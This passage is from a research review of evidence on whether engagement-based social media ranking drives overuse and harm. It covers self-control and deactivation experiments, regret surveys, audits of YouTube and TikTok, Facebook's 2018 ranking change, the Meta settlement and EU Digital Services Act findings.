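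Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had learned from people's responses. In the weeks after the campaign, it recommended more of the categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds. The share of videos about games, for example, rose by 3.9%, while the share about current affairs fell by 1.3%. Use of live streams, which the boosted feed did not select, stayed the same. If the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app, use of live streams should have risen too.

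This is good evidence that the feed changed, but the explanation that the model had learned of a neglected taste for celebrities is harder to accept. Celebrity videos rose only from 2.03% of recommendations to 2.04% in the eight weeks after the campaign. Even if the whole rise came from the one person in six who saw a reminder because of the boost, their increase would still be small. The same calculation implies that these people nearly doubled their night-time use during the campaign, which is a lot to attribute to slightly more celebrities and games. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences are not statistically significant.

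Whatever the exact mechanism, the experiment shows that adding a well-meant bonus to a ranking score can backfire. The campaign succeeded by the platform's own measure, which was whether the reminders reached people. It took a control group and a measure of late-night use to discover that the campaign had backfired, and two more months of data to discover that the effect lasted.

The same process may affect the browser experiments. X and Facebook still recorded how participants reacted to the rearranged feeds, and their models could train on those reactions. Some of the extra time on X might therefore have come from improvements in X's own recommendations, though nobody has tested this.

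### Letting users choose

A platform could let people set their own objectives instead of choosing one for everyone. The main difficulty is that most controls are used by only 1% or 2% of people, according to Hendrix's interview with Stray and Iyer, so the default ranking determines what nearly everyone sees. A simple, visible choice can attract more people. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of participants were using the chronological tab before the study began, although these were active users who had agreed to take part in research.

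Small buttons on each post also get more use than settings menus. Facebook and Instagram put a cross on posts that people can click to remove the post and signal that they did not want it. Stray says that people's use of this button closely matches what they say about posts in surveys, and it is much cheaper to collect. X's negative weight for "not interested" uses the same kind of signal. People can use these buttons to reject individual posts, but not to say what they want the feed to achieve.

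Stray expects language models to make such requests easier, so that someone could ask for fewer videos about trains or for something more cheerful. The platform would still have to decide what to do when a person asks for fewer train videos and then watches every one that appears. If the model keeps training on watch time, that viewing will push it towards recommending more train videos, despite the request.

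## Surveys and self-control experiments: whether people value what they watch

The complaint that people spend too long on social media can contain three separate claims. These are that people use the products more than they want to, that using them does harm, and that engagement-based ranking is to blame rather than notifications, endless scrolling or having friends there.

Researchers can test for overuse by asking people which sessions they regret, or by offering them a way to limit their own use and seeing whether they take it. To test for harm, researchers have to get a randomly chosen group to use an app less, then compare how that group feels with how the other participants feel. None of these methods isolates the effect of the ranking, because someone who leaves Instagram also gives up the notifications and contact with friends there. Isolating it requires an experiment that changes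 only the ranking and leaves the rest of the app alone.

### What "addiction" means

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, use "addiction" as economists do, to mean a combination of habit and poor self-control. Habit means that using something today increases the desire for it tomorrow. Poor self-control means that people use more of it today than they would have chosen in advance. Cigarettes involve both. A habit alone may be harmless or even useful, like practising the piano.

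The clinical definition of addiction is stricter than the economic one. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, classifies gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, marked by persistent gambling despite harmful consequences, but does not list social media addiction. Someone who scrolls for 20 unwanted minutes every evening could therefore count as addicted in the economic sense without having any disorder.

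Questionnaires can also make addiction look more common than it is. In a survey for the *Digital Addiction* experiment, 84% of participants often or always had at least one sign of "moderate" addiction. But one of those signs was checking the phone immediately on waking, which more than 70% did. A smaller share, 41%, had at least one sign that the researchers class as more severe.

Psychologists also disagree about what drives problematic use. According to *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), some think it is an addiction and that a nearly endless supply of small rewards keeps it going, while others think it is a habit and that cues such as notifications and app icons set it off. The difference matters for recommenders because better predictions improve the rewards but don't change the app icon.

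### A bonus and a time limit

In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. That drop shows only that people respond to money, but without a habit, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped. Instead, the group used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

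To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most people could not override them immediately. A person with perfect self-control has no use for such a tool, since they can stop when they want to. Yet 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks, without being paid to. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and on average they would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

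Allcott and colleagues then used a model to combine the two results. Habit amplifies a self-control problem, because an unwanted half-hour today makes another more likely next week. For every minute of use that the bonus removed, use was 0.34 minutes lower in the next period and 0.21 minutes lower in the one after. If the effect keeps fading at that rate, the later reductions add up to about 0.9 minutes. By this rough calculation, permanently removing 22 minutes a day would eventually lower use by a total of about 42 minutes a day. The researchers' full model gives 48 minutes, or 31% of participants' use of the six apps.

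Unlike the measured 16% effect, the 31% depends on the model. Under the model's account of habit, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as people's habits weakened. It instead declined slightly, which the researchers think could reflect some loss of motivation. On the other hand, they assumed that the limits removed self-control problems completely, which is unlikely, and most of their alternative assumptions gave a figure higher than 31%.

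The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so offering the tool alone would probably have had less effect. The experiment included only adults and left out TikTok, so it is weak evidence in today's arguments about short video and teenagers.

Participants varied widely around the average, so the evidence for overuse is strong for many people but doesn't apply to everyone. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% wanted no change in their phone time, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

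### Which sessions people regret

Surveys taken soon after people put down their phones can separate wanted from unwanted use more precisely. Ahmed and colleagues followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and surveyed them on 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between the intended and actual length of a session predicted regret about twice as strongly as the actual length. Once the researchers accounted for this gap, length predicted regret half as strongly as before. People regretted sessions more at night and when they had come straight from an app they used for work.

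Part of this result may be circular. The gap was measured by people's own perception, and someone who regrets a session may be more inclined to say that they never meant to stay so long. But Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study of 86,402 app sessions in which duration also did not predict how meaningful or problematic a session felt. This supports the temptation models' argument that a platform cannot tell from watch time alone whether it has served someone well.

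Larger surveys give less detail but show how common the complaint is. The Lisbon Council's *Attitudes Towards Social Media Algorithms (2025)* reports that 57% of the 12- to 17-year-olds surveyed in five European countries said algorithms made them spend more time online than they intended. Teenagers can report the extra time reliably enough, but they can't know how much of it the algorithm caused.

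People also reject individual videos. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that about 29% of 27,000 Kuaishou users pressed "do not recommend" or "report" on at least one video in a month. That share includes anyone who disliked a video enough to react, even if it was one video in thousands. It also misses videos that people watched to the end and regretted, since people are unlikely to report a video for being too absorbing.

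### Whether people feel better without it

People might regret an hour of scrolling even if it did them no harm. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, the bonus group, which gave up nearly an hour a day, scored 0.09 SD higher on an index of well-being. The group with time limits scored 0.04 SD higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The gains were mainly in concentration, and neither group reported significantly more happiness or less depression or anxiety.

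A much larger experiment found effects of about the same size. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta to recruit 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They paid 27% of participants $150 to leave the platform for six weeks. The others received $25 to leave for only the first week, so everyone knew the study was about deactivation. At the end, both groups reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

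| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Significant on its own | yes | yes |
| Significant after correcting for the study's many other outcomes | yes | no |
| Where the freed time went | mostly to other apps | entirely to other apps |

For comparison, the average psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 SD. The Facebook effect seemed to come mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance.

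People who left Instagram spent the time on other apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with those apps and provides little evidence about the effects of less screen time. If the other apps had similar effects on mood, the measured difference would be small even if they and Instagram were all harmful.

Smaller trials report larger benefits. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants in total. Cutting down on social media or giving it up reduced depression symptoms by 0.25 SD (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41), after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. These trials often restricted social media in general, so participants had fewer substitutes. They also averaged only about 150 people each, and someone who gives up social media for a study on mood can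 easily guess what the researchers hope to find. The true average benefit for adults is probably modest, and closer to the large experiment's figures when people leave only one platform.

### Adolescents, short video and sleep

The dispute is sharpest over adolescents, whom most of these experiments exclude. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) argues from seven lines of evidence that the harm is large enough to affect whole populations. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song think their own estimates could be too low for young people, who may form habits more easily and notice their self-control problems less. But they say the benefits may also be larger at that age, and their data cannot settle either point.

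Simple comparisons of heavy and light users are hard to interpret. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026*, people who used social media for seven or more hours a day were more likely than light users to be very dissatisfied with life. They were also more likely to be completely satisfied, as were people who did not use it at all. If more use simply made everyone less happy, the heaviest users would not be overrepresented among the most satisfied.

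Research on sleep has the same weakness. *Associations between different types of screen-based sedentary behavior and sleep*, a study of Chinese pupils, links watching short videos to a lower risk of insufficient sleep in elementary and high school, but not in junior high school. After seeing this result, the researchers suggested that videos relax young children before bed and that living in dormitories limits how much high-school students watch. But a dormitory that restricts phones may also enforce a bedtime, which would produce the same pattern even if the videos had no effect.

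*How short-video usage influences college students' daily lives* discusses research suggesting that procrastination and lack of exercise may link problematic short-video use to poor sleep among college students. For example, someone who is putting off an essay may both scroll and go to bed late. *Effect of impact mechanism and intervention measures on sleep quality* adds that most studies have not separated screen time by type of algorithm or content.

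The best evidence that ranking can affect bedtime is still the short-video platform's bedtime campaign, a randomised change to the ranking that increased late-night use. But the logs recorded only when people used the app, and people may stay awake after closing it.

### Apps that many users wish did not exist

The Wellbeing Research Centre notes that people who felt happier after a month without Facebook still wanted a lot of money to stay off it for another month. This could be a failure of self-control. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, which is that being the only one to leave may be worse than staying, even for someone who would be happiest if nobody used the platform.

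To measure how much more than 1,000 American college students valued TikTok, researchers asked each for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate it for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an offer at random, and the student would get the deal only if the offer was at least as high as their stated minimum. This gave students a reason to state their true minimum. A student whose true minimum was $50 would miss a $60 offer if they said $70, and might have to quit for $40 if they said $30.

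The researchers then changed what would happen to everyone else. In one version, they would also ask the other participants at the university to deactivate, and some presumably would. In the last version, all the participants would do so, including the student, who could ask for money or offer to pay for it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for four weeks:

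| What happens | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user quits alone | user wants $55 | user wants $47 |
| Others are asked to quit too | user wants $39 | user wants $37 |
| All participants on campus quit, as valued by users | user would pay $24 | user would pay $6 |
| All participants on campus quit, as valued by users and non-users together | student would pay $43 | student would pay $9 |

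(The figures of $59 and $28 for TikTok in Donaldson (2026), *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, differ slightly but show the same pattern.)

These answers are consistent, though they look contradictory. If a campus without TikTok is assigned a value of zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to the average user, who would pay $24 for a campus without it. The same user would need another $55 to quit alone, so being the only one without TikTok is worth −$79. Users keep using TikTok every day because quitting alone would be worse, and their steady use looks like satisfaction.

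Among users who stayed on an app they wished would disappear, fear of missing out was the most common main reason, given by 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok. As a check, the researchers also asked about map apps, which have no social side, and only 5% of students preferred a world without them.

Whether most users feel trapped depends on the question asked. For TikTok, 60% of users put a negative value on the app in the campus-wide scenario, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without it. For Instagram, the shares were 46% and 57%. A month-long break shared by the whole campus may appeal to people who would not want the app gone forever. Students also probably care more than older adults about which apps their peers use.

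The result nevertheless weakens a common argument for the value of social media. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse in the United States at about $20 billion a year, while estimates of a single platform's value to its users run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. But standard estimates assume that everyone else keeps using the platform. They count the $55 a student must be paid to quit TikTok alone as a benefit of the app, even though TikTok's popularity makes quitting so unpleasant.

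Donaldson presents the trap as an alternative to addiction, but one person can have both problems, and each needs a different remedy. A time limit helps someone who intended to stop after ten minutes, but not someone who is afraid of being left out, because their friends would need to leave as well.

### Whether the ranking is to blame

The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook showed that ranking increases use, but it is much harder to tell how much of the extra time people regretted.

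The most detailed evidence comes from Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* They captured the phone screens of 17 people every five seconds for a week and used a language model to sort 34,313 screenshots by activity. At the end of each day, participants marked the sessions they regretted. They were most likely to regret viewing comments and algorithmically recommended content. When they opened an app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time, and regretted these sessions slightly more.

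This fits the idea that recommendations pull people away from what they came for, but the sample was only 17 people, and nobody assigned the activities at random. People may turn to recommended videos when they are already bored or avoiding work, and then regret avoiding it.

The YouTube experiment in *SwitchTube* suggests the opposite. Its 46 participants used a special YouTube app, trying one version with recommendations and others that let them do without. With recommendations, they started more videos but spent less time watching overall. The special app probably accounted for only a small part of their viewing, though. They typically spent 87 minutes a day on YouTube on their phones, and anyone who missed the recommendations could open the ordinary app.

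The design of the interface also matters. *Can't Stop* (2026) describes a week-long test with 104 users of short-video apps, in which a plain pop-up telling people to stop worked better than visual effects or vibrations that grew stronger as they scrolled. People with low self-control benefited most from the pop-up. In another experiment, which Ahmed and colleagues cite, a short wait before an app opened reduced openings by 57% over six weeks. Neither test changed the recommendations, but these results don't rule out recommendations as a cause of overuse, because a remedy can work without removing the cause.

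Friends are probably a weaker explanation on TikTok than on Instagram. In the viewing records used in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), three-quarters of TikTok users got less than 15% of their videos from accounts they followed. Users with higher addiction scores favoured those accounts slightly more than other users did, but nearly everyone watched mostly strangers' videos picked by the algorithm.

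There is even less evidence that ranking for engagement itself makes people unhappy. Neither the X experiment nor *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* found a measurable change in well-being, though both could have missed an effect as small as the 0.06 SD effect of leaving Facebook.

Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both increase use, but people choosing in advance would turn the addictive ones off. To apply this test to ranking, researchers could ask users, before they open the app, whether they want that evening's feed ranked, and perhaps how much they would pay to get their choice. Participants in the time-limit experiment answered this kind of question about their minutes of use, but they could not choose a different ranking.

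### What personalised ranking is worth to users

When a 2025 survey asked more than 6,000 people across six countries about personalised recommendations, only a fifth said they would turn them off, according to eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), an article about Australia's plan to make platforms offer that choice. Lisa Harrison, a media lecturer quoted in the article, expects people who do switch to find their new feed quieter.

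The answer may partly reflect habit, but personalisation also has measurable value for shoppers. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left shoppers substantially better off than a bestseller list did, though some gained much more than others. A bestseller list serves people with common tastes well enough, but someone looking for an unusual lamp has to scroll a long way to find it.

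That experiment is weaker evidence about social feeds, where people don't show that they want an item by paying for it. Milli and colleagues surveyed Twitter users, who barely preferred the ranked feed's tweets to the chronological feed's.

People can want a personalised feed without wanting it ranked by engagement, since the same models could rank it by a different score. In the Lisbon Council survey, half of the teenagers saw practical benefits in algorithms, and 68% wanted more control over what their feeds contained.

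## Audits, internal documents and official findings on deployed feeds

Outsiders can rarely run experiments on TikTok's or Instagram's ranking, so they have relied on test accounts, viewing histories that users donate and, since 2021, company documents that leaked or came out in court.

### How an outside audit works

In a sock-puppet audit, a program runs fake accounts and records what the feed recommends to each one. Each account follows a fixed rule, such as watching every video about dieting to the end and skipping everything else. If two accounts differ only in their rule, any consistent difference between their feeds comes from how the recommender responds to their behaviour. The method's weakness is that no real person behaves so single-mindedly.

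Donated histories come from real people, who can request their data from a platform under European privacy law or install a browser extension that records what they see. These records mix what the system recommended with what the person went looking for. Suppose 30 of the 100 videos someone watched last month promoted a conspiracy theory. If the person reached 25 of them through subscriptions or links on other sites, and five through recommendations, the recommender played a small part. A list of the videos alone would not show whether recommendations led to five of them or 25.

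Bekavac and Mayer point out that both methods can show how a system behaves but not why. They cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which examined source code, and that one did not concern a recommender. Their own audit of X's code is a rare exception.

### YouTube and political extremism

Many audits of YouTube test whether its recommendations gradually lead ordinary viewers towards extreme politics. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon et al., 2023) used 100,000 sock puppet accounts. Partisan accounts received videos that suited their politics, and for right-leaning accounts this tendency grew as they followed more recommendations. But the videos did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts followed recommendations.

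Channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting QAnon, supplied a growing share of the recommendations, though never more than 2.5%. About 36% of the accounts encountered at least one. A small share can still reach many people. If each recommendation has a 2.5% chance of being problematic, about 40% of people who see 20 recommendations will see at least one problematic one.

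*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,181 Americans. Most viewing of alternative and extremist channels came from a small group who already held strong racial and gender resentments. These people often subscribed to the channels or reached them through links from outside YouTube. YouTube rarely recommended the channels to people who did not subscribe to them.

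Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of users' choices from that of YouTube's recommendations more directly in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Several bots first watched the same videos as a real person, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then continued with the videos the person had chosen, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots following recommendations watched less partisan content than the bot that copied the person. The difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos.

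This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommender was pushing people beyond what they would choose, but weaker evidence about where their tastes came from, because earlier recommendations may have helped shape the choices in those histories. YouTube had also changed its system in 2019 to recommend fewer borderline videos, and nobody can now test the older version.

Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the recommendations shown to nearly 9,000 people on a site built to resemble YouTube and surveyed them, in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy opinions. Like the other short experiments, this one could not measure the effects of years of exposure.

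### TikTok and accounts set up as minors

The evidence of narrowing is stronger on TikTok. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* ran more than 100 automated accounts for its investigation *Inside TikTok's Algorithm*. One was programmed to linger on sad videos. After 224 videos and about 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression.

TikTok objected that bots do not represent real users, who have varied interests. That is a good reason not to treat 93% as typical, but it doesn't explain how quickly the feed responded when the only signal was how long the bots lingered on videos.

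Viewing histories donated by users suggest a more varied feed. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere et al., 2024) estimates that TikTok drew on a user's apparent interests for 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos. The rest looked more like exploration. Because this is an average, a small group of users could still have had much narrower feeds, and that group matters most in arguments about self-harm or eating disorders.

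For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up eight accounts with a stated age of 13, two in each of four countries. Its researchers paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health, and recorded each account's first 30 minutes. One account received a video about suicide within three minutes. Accounts with "loseweight" in their names received about three times as many videos in the group's harmful categories as the others. But the group did not separate videos that encouraged self-harm or eating disorders from videos about recovery, so its counts overstate the dangerous material. Eight accounts are also too few for precise comparisons.

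In 2023, the Tech Transparency Project tested YouTube's recommendations with accounts that imitated nine-year-old boys who liked video games. The account that clicked on recommended videos received 382 videos about real firearms in a month, while the one that ignored them received 34. Clicks strongly affected later recommendations in this test, although a real child would not click on everything.

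These results are compatible with the political audits, because people use "rabbit hole" for two different effects. A feed can keep repeating a subject without becoming more extreme, and repetition alone may harm someone who is already depressed. The YouTube studies provide evidence about extremism, but little about repeated videos on dieting or sadness.

### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" change is the best-documented case of a company changing its ranking objective for all its users. Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018 that the feed would favour posts that led friends and family to interact, and show less news and video that people watched passively. According to Hagey and Horwitz's (2021) *Wall Street Journal* article on leaked documents, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the company also had a business reason, since comments,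 likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and employees feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

Facebook measured success with a points system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Multipliers then raised or lowered the total depending on how close the people were. Before multipliers, a post with 20 likes and eight substantial comments would earn 260 points, more than a post with 200 likes and no comments, even if the eight comments were an argument.

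Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, warned a Facebook executive that divisive posts were doing unusually well. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the new ranking rewarded attacks on opponents. One party in Poland estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Facebook's own data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

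The company then made partial corrections. Part of the formula had given posts credit for the further reactions they were likely to set off when shared. Facebook removed this credit for political and health posts in 2020, after tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. Staff proposed a broader change, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not accept one that materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure that staff thought was causing the problem.

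Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that in 2017 Facebook gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. Its researchers later found that posts that drew many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity did not measurably fall.

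Facebook replied that any ranking formula can be exploited, that it employs teams to limit the damage, and that political divisions had been growing long before 2018. Zuckerberg called it illogical to think that the company promotes anger for profit, because advertisers do not want their ads beside angry posts. The documents are compatible with that denial, since they describe employees who chose a target hoping to improve the site, discovered side effects, and then found the target hard to give up.

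Facebook changed the feed for everyone, so the case offers rare evidence of how creators respond to a new ranking. But there was no control group, and the Polish figure is one party's estimate of its own behaviour, so the case gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect. The evidence on the zero weight for anger is stronger, because Facebook could compare users with and without that change.

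### What the companies' own research found about young people

Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, traces the American states' lawsuit to an investigation that followed newspaper reports in 2021 on Meta's research. In the most quoted of those studies, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Both results reflect what girls believed and don't show what their mood would have been without the app.

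Meta's Project Mercury study came closer to testing cause and effect. According to court filings by American school districts, which Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and says it did so because the method was flawed.

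That criticism is partly valid, because participants' expectations may have affected their answers. But published deactivation experiments have the same weakness, and the result is in the same direction as the small improvement that Allcott and colleagues measured with Meta's cooperation.

At the states' trial in August 2026, the former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that the company put profit before safety, and that its product teams focused on how often and for how long people used its apps. According to Ortutay, he told the court that Meta makes no money from people who stop using its products. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record on child safety. Béjar's account is good evidence of what teams tried to increase, and it fits the success measures in published papers on recommenders, but it does not measure how the extra minutes affected teenagers.

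The internal document most relevant to ranking comes from TikTok. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded an explanation from the company in August 2026.

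It is impossible to tell from his case whether the changes would have saved him. But if TikTok assigned people to the group at random, it can make a comparison that outside researchers cannot, between very large numbers of people whose feeds differed in how often they repeated harmful subjects. With a group of that size, it could detect small differences in self-harm searches or in survey answers about mood.

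### The American cases

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the verdict at $6 million. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that in June the judge refused the companies' request to overturn it. Meta appealed, and YouTube followed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

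The states' case against Meta ended without a verdict. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial in Oakland on 18 August, and on 26 August Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and four territories. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

Meta's teen social media settlement guarantees $12 billion of the roughly $17 billion reported in headlines. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the other $5 billion or so depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable restrictions and payments. If they do, Meta must also lengthen its night-time block and tighten its daily limit for teenagers.

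The judge signed the agreement the same day. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), Meta has six months to change its products and ten years to pay. It must lock teenagers out after two hours a day and overnight, and hide like counts by default. It will also stop push notifications during school hours. The deadline for most of these changes is in early 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effects.

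The settlement changes the ranking of teenagers' feeds very little. Teenagers will be able to switch to a chronological feed that is not personalised, but the ranked feed remains the default, and few people change defaults. Infinite scroll also stays. The daily limit may weaken the incentive to maximise viewing time, since a teenager who has reached two hours cannot watch any more that day, but the incentive is unchanged for teenagers who use the apps for less time.

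The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. The campaign group calculates that $17 billion over ten years comes to about ten days of Meta's profit each year, and says this leaves intact the advertising model that rewards attention. Techdirt's *Meta’s $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) objects to the remedies. Meta must estimate the age of every user, including adults, in the participating states and territories, and will collect more data about teenagers to enforce the limits on their accounts. New users who have not had an age check after 14 days will get a teenager's account, even if they say they are adults.

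An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. That could produce the best outside evidence so far on how teenagers use Instagram. However, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential.

Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal school-district case in May, before trial. The next, brought by the Tucson Unified School District, is due to go to trial in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026).

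### The European Commission and TikTok's recommender

European regulators have addressed ranking more extensively than the American settlement did. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the risks their services create, including those from the design of their recommenders, and Article 35 requires the platforms to reduce them.

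In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender breached the Digital Services Act. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender, according to Computer Weekly's *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Gizmodo, quoted in *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*. On 24 July the Commission issued a second preliminary finding against TikTok, on the safety of minors' accounts. One of the issues was that TikTok can recommend public videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026).

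The Commission also accused Meta of breaching the act through the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram (Moon, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*, 10 July 2026). This case seems to have gone less deeply into ranking, since officials later described their November action against TikTok as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

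That November finding is also preliminary. The Commission argues that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends, and that TikTok neither properly assessed this risk nor did enough to reduce it. Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because they were concerned with repetition rather than any single video.

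TikTok already had tools for varying a feed. Investigators concluded that its method for spreading out similar videos was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. They did not examine the exact algorithm, and one official said they did not need to. They are keeping some of their test methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

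The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what people say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. TikTok could move in that direction by multiplying predicted viewing time by stated interest. If someone had asked for less about dieting, a diet video could then rank below a cooking video even if they would watch the diet video for longer.

Most people state few preferences. A platform could train a model to predict the rest, as YouTube does with survey ratings, but that model would probably use viewing behaviour as an input. Viewing time would then still affect the feed, though only as evidence of what the person would say they prefer.

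TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual global revenue. In September the Commission also proposed a KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement signals alone. Much would depend on how the final law defines "alone" and how courts interpret it, because a platform could add one survey question to its formula, give it a tiny weight, and claim to comply.

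### What a verdict or finding proves about cause

The Los Angeles jury decided a case about one person and two whole products. A California jury can hold a company liable if its product was a substantial factor in the harm, even if other things contributed. The verdict therefore doesn't separate the effects of ranking from those of autoplay or notifications, and it gives no estimate of the effect on an average teenager.

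An app can cause many cases of depression even when it probably did not cause any particular one. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 teenagers would become depressed without an app, and 120 do with it. If the app never prevents a case, 20 of those 120 would not have become depressed without it. With no other information, the chance that any one of the 120 is among those 20 is 17%, well below the "more likely than not" standard of a civil court. Yet among 10 million teenagers, the app would cause 200,000 extra cases. A jury could also be right that an app badly harmed one person even if its average effect were zero.

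A settlement proves less than a verdict because no court has decided the facts. Meta had good reasons to settle whether or not the claims were true, since it had put the possible penalties at up to $1.4 trillion, though legal experts considered such a sum very unlikely.

The Commission can find that a platform breached Article 34 by failing to assess a risk properly, even if nobody can show that the risk harmed a particular user. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that the November findings therefore have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. If the Commission confirms them, the findings will be good evidence that TikTok repeats sensitive subjects and that its safeguards work poorly. Showing how much this worsens people's mental health would still require a comparison, such as the one TikTok's own control group might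 provide.

### The right to a feed without profiling

People in the EU can refuse personalised ranking on the largest platforms. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires each of these platforms to offer at least one version of its recommender that is not based on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's interests.

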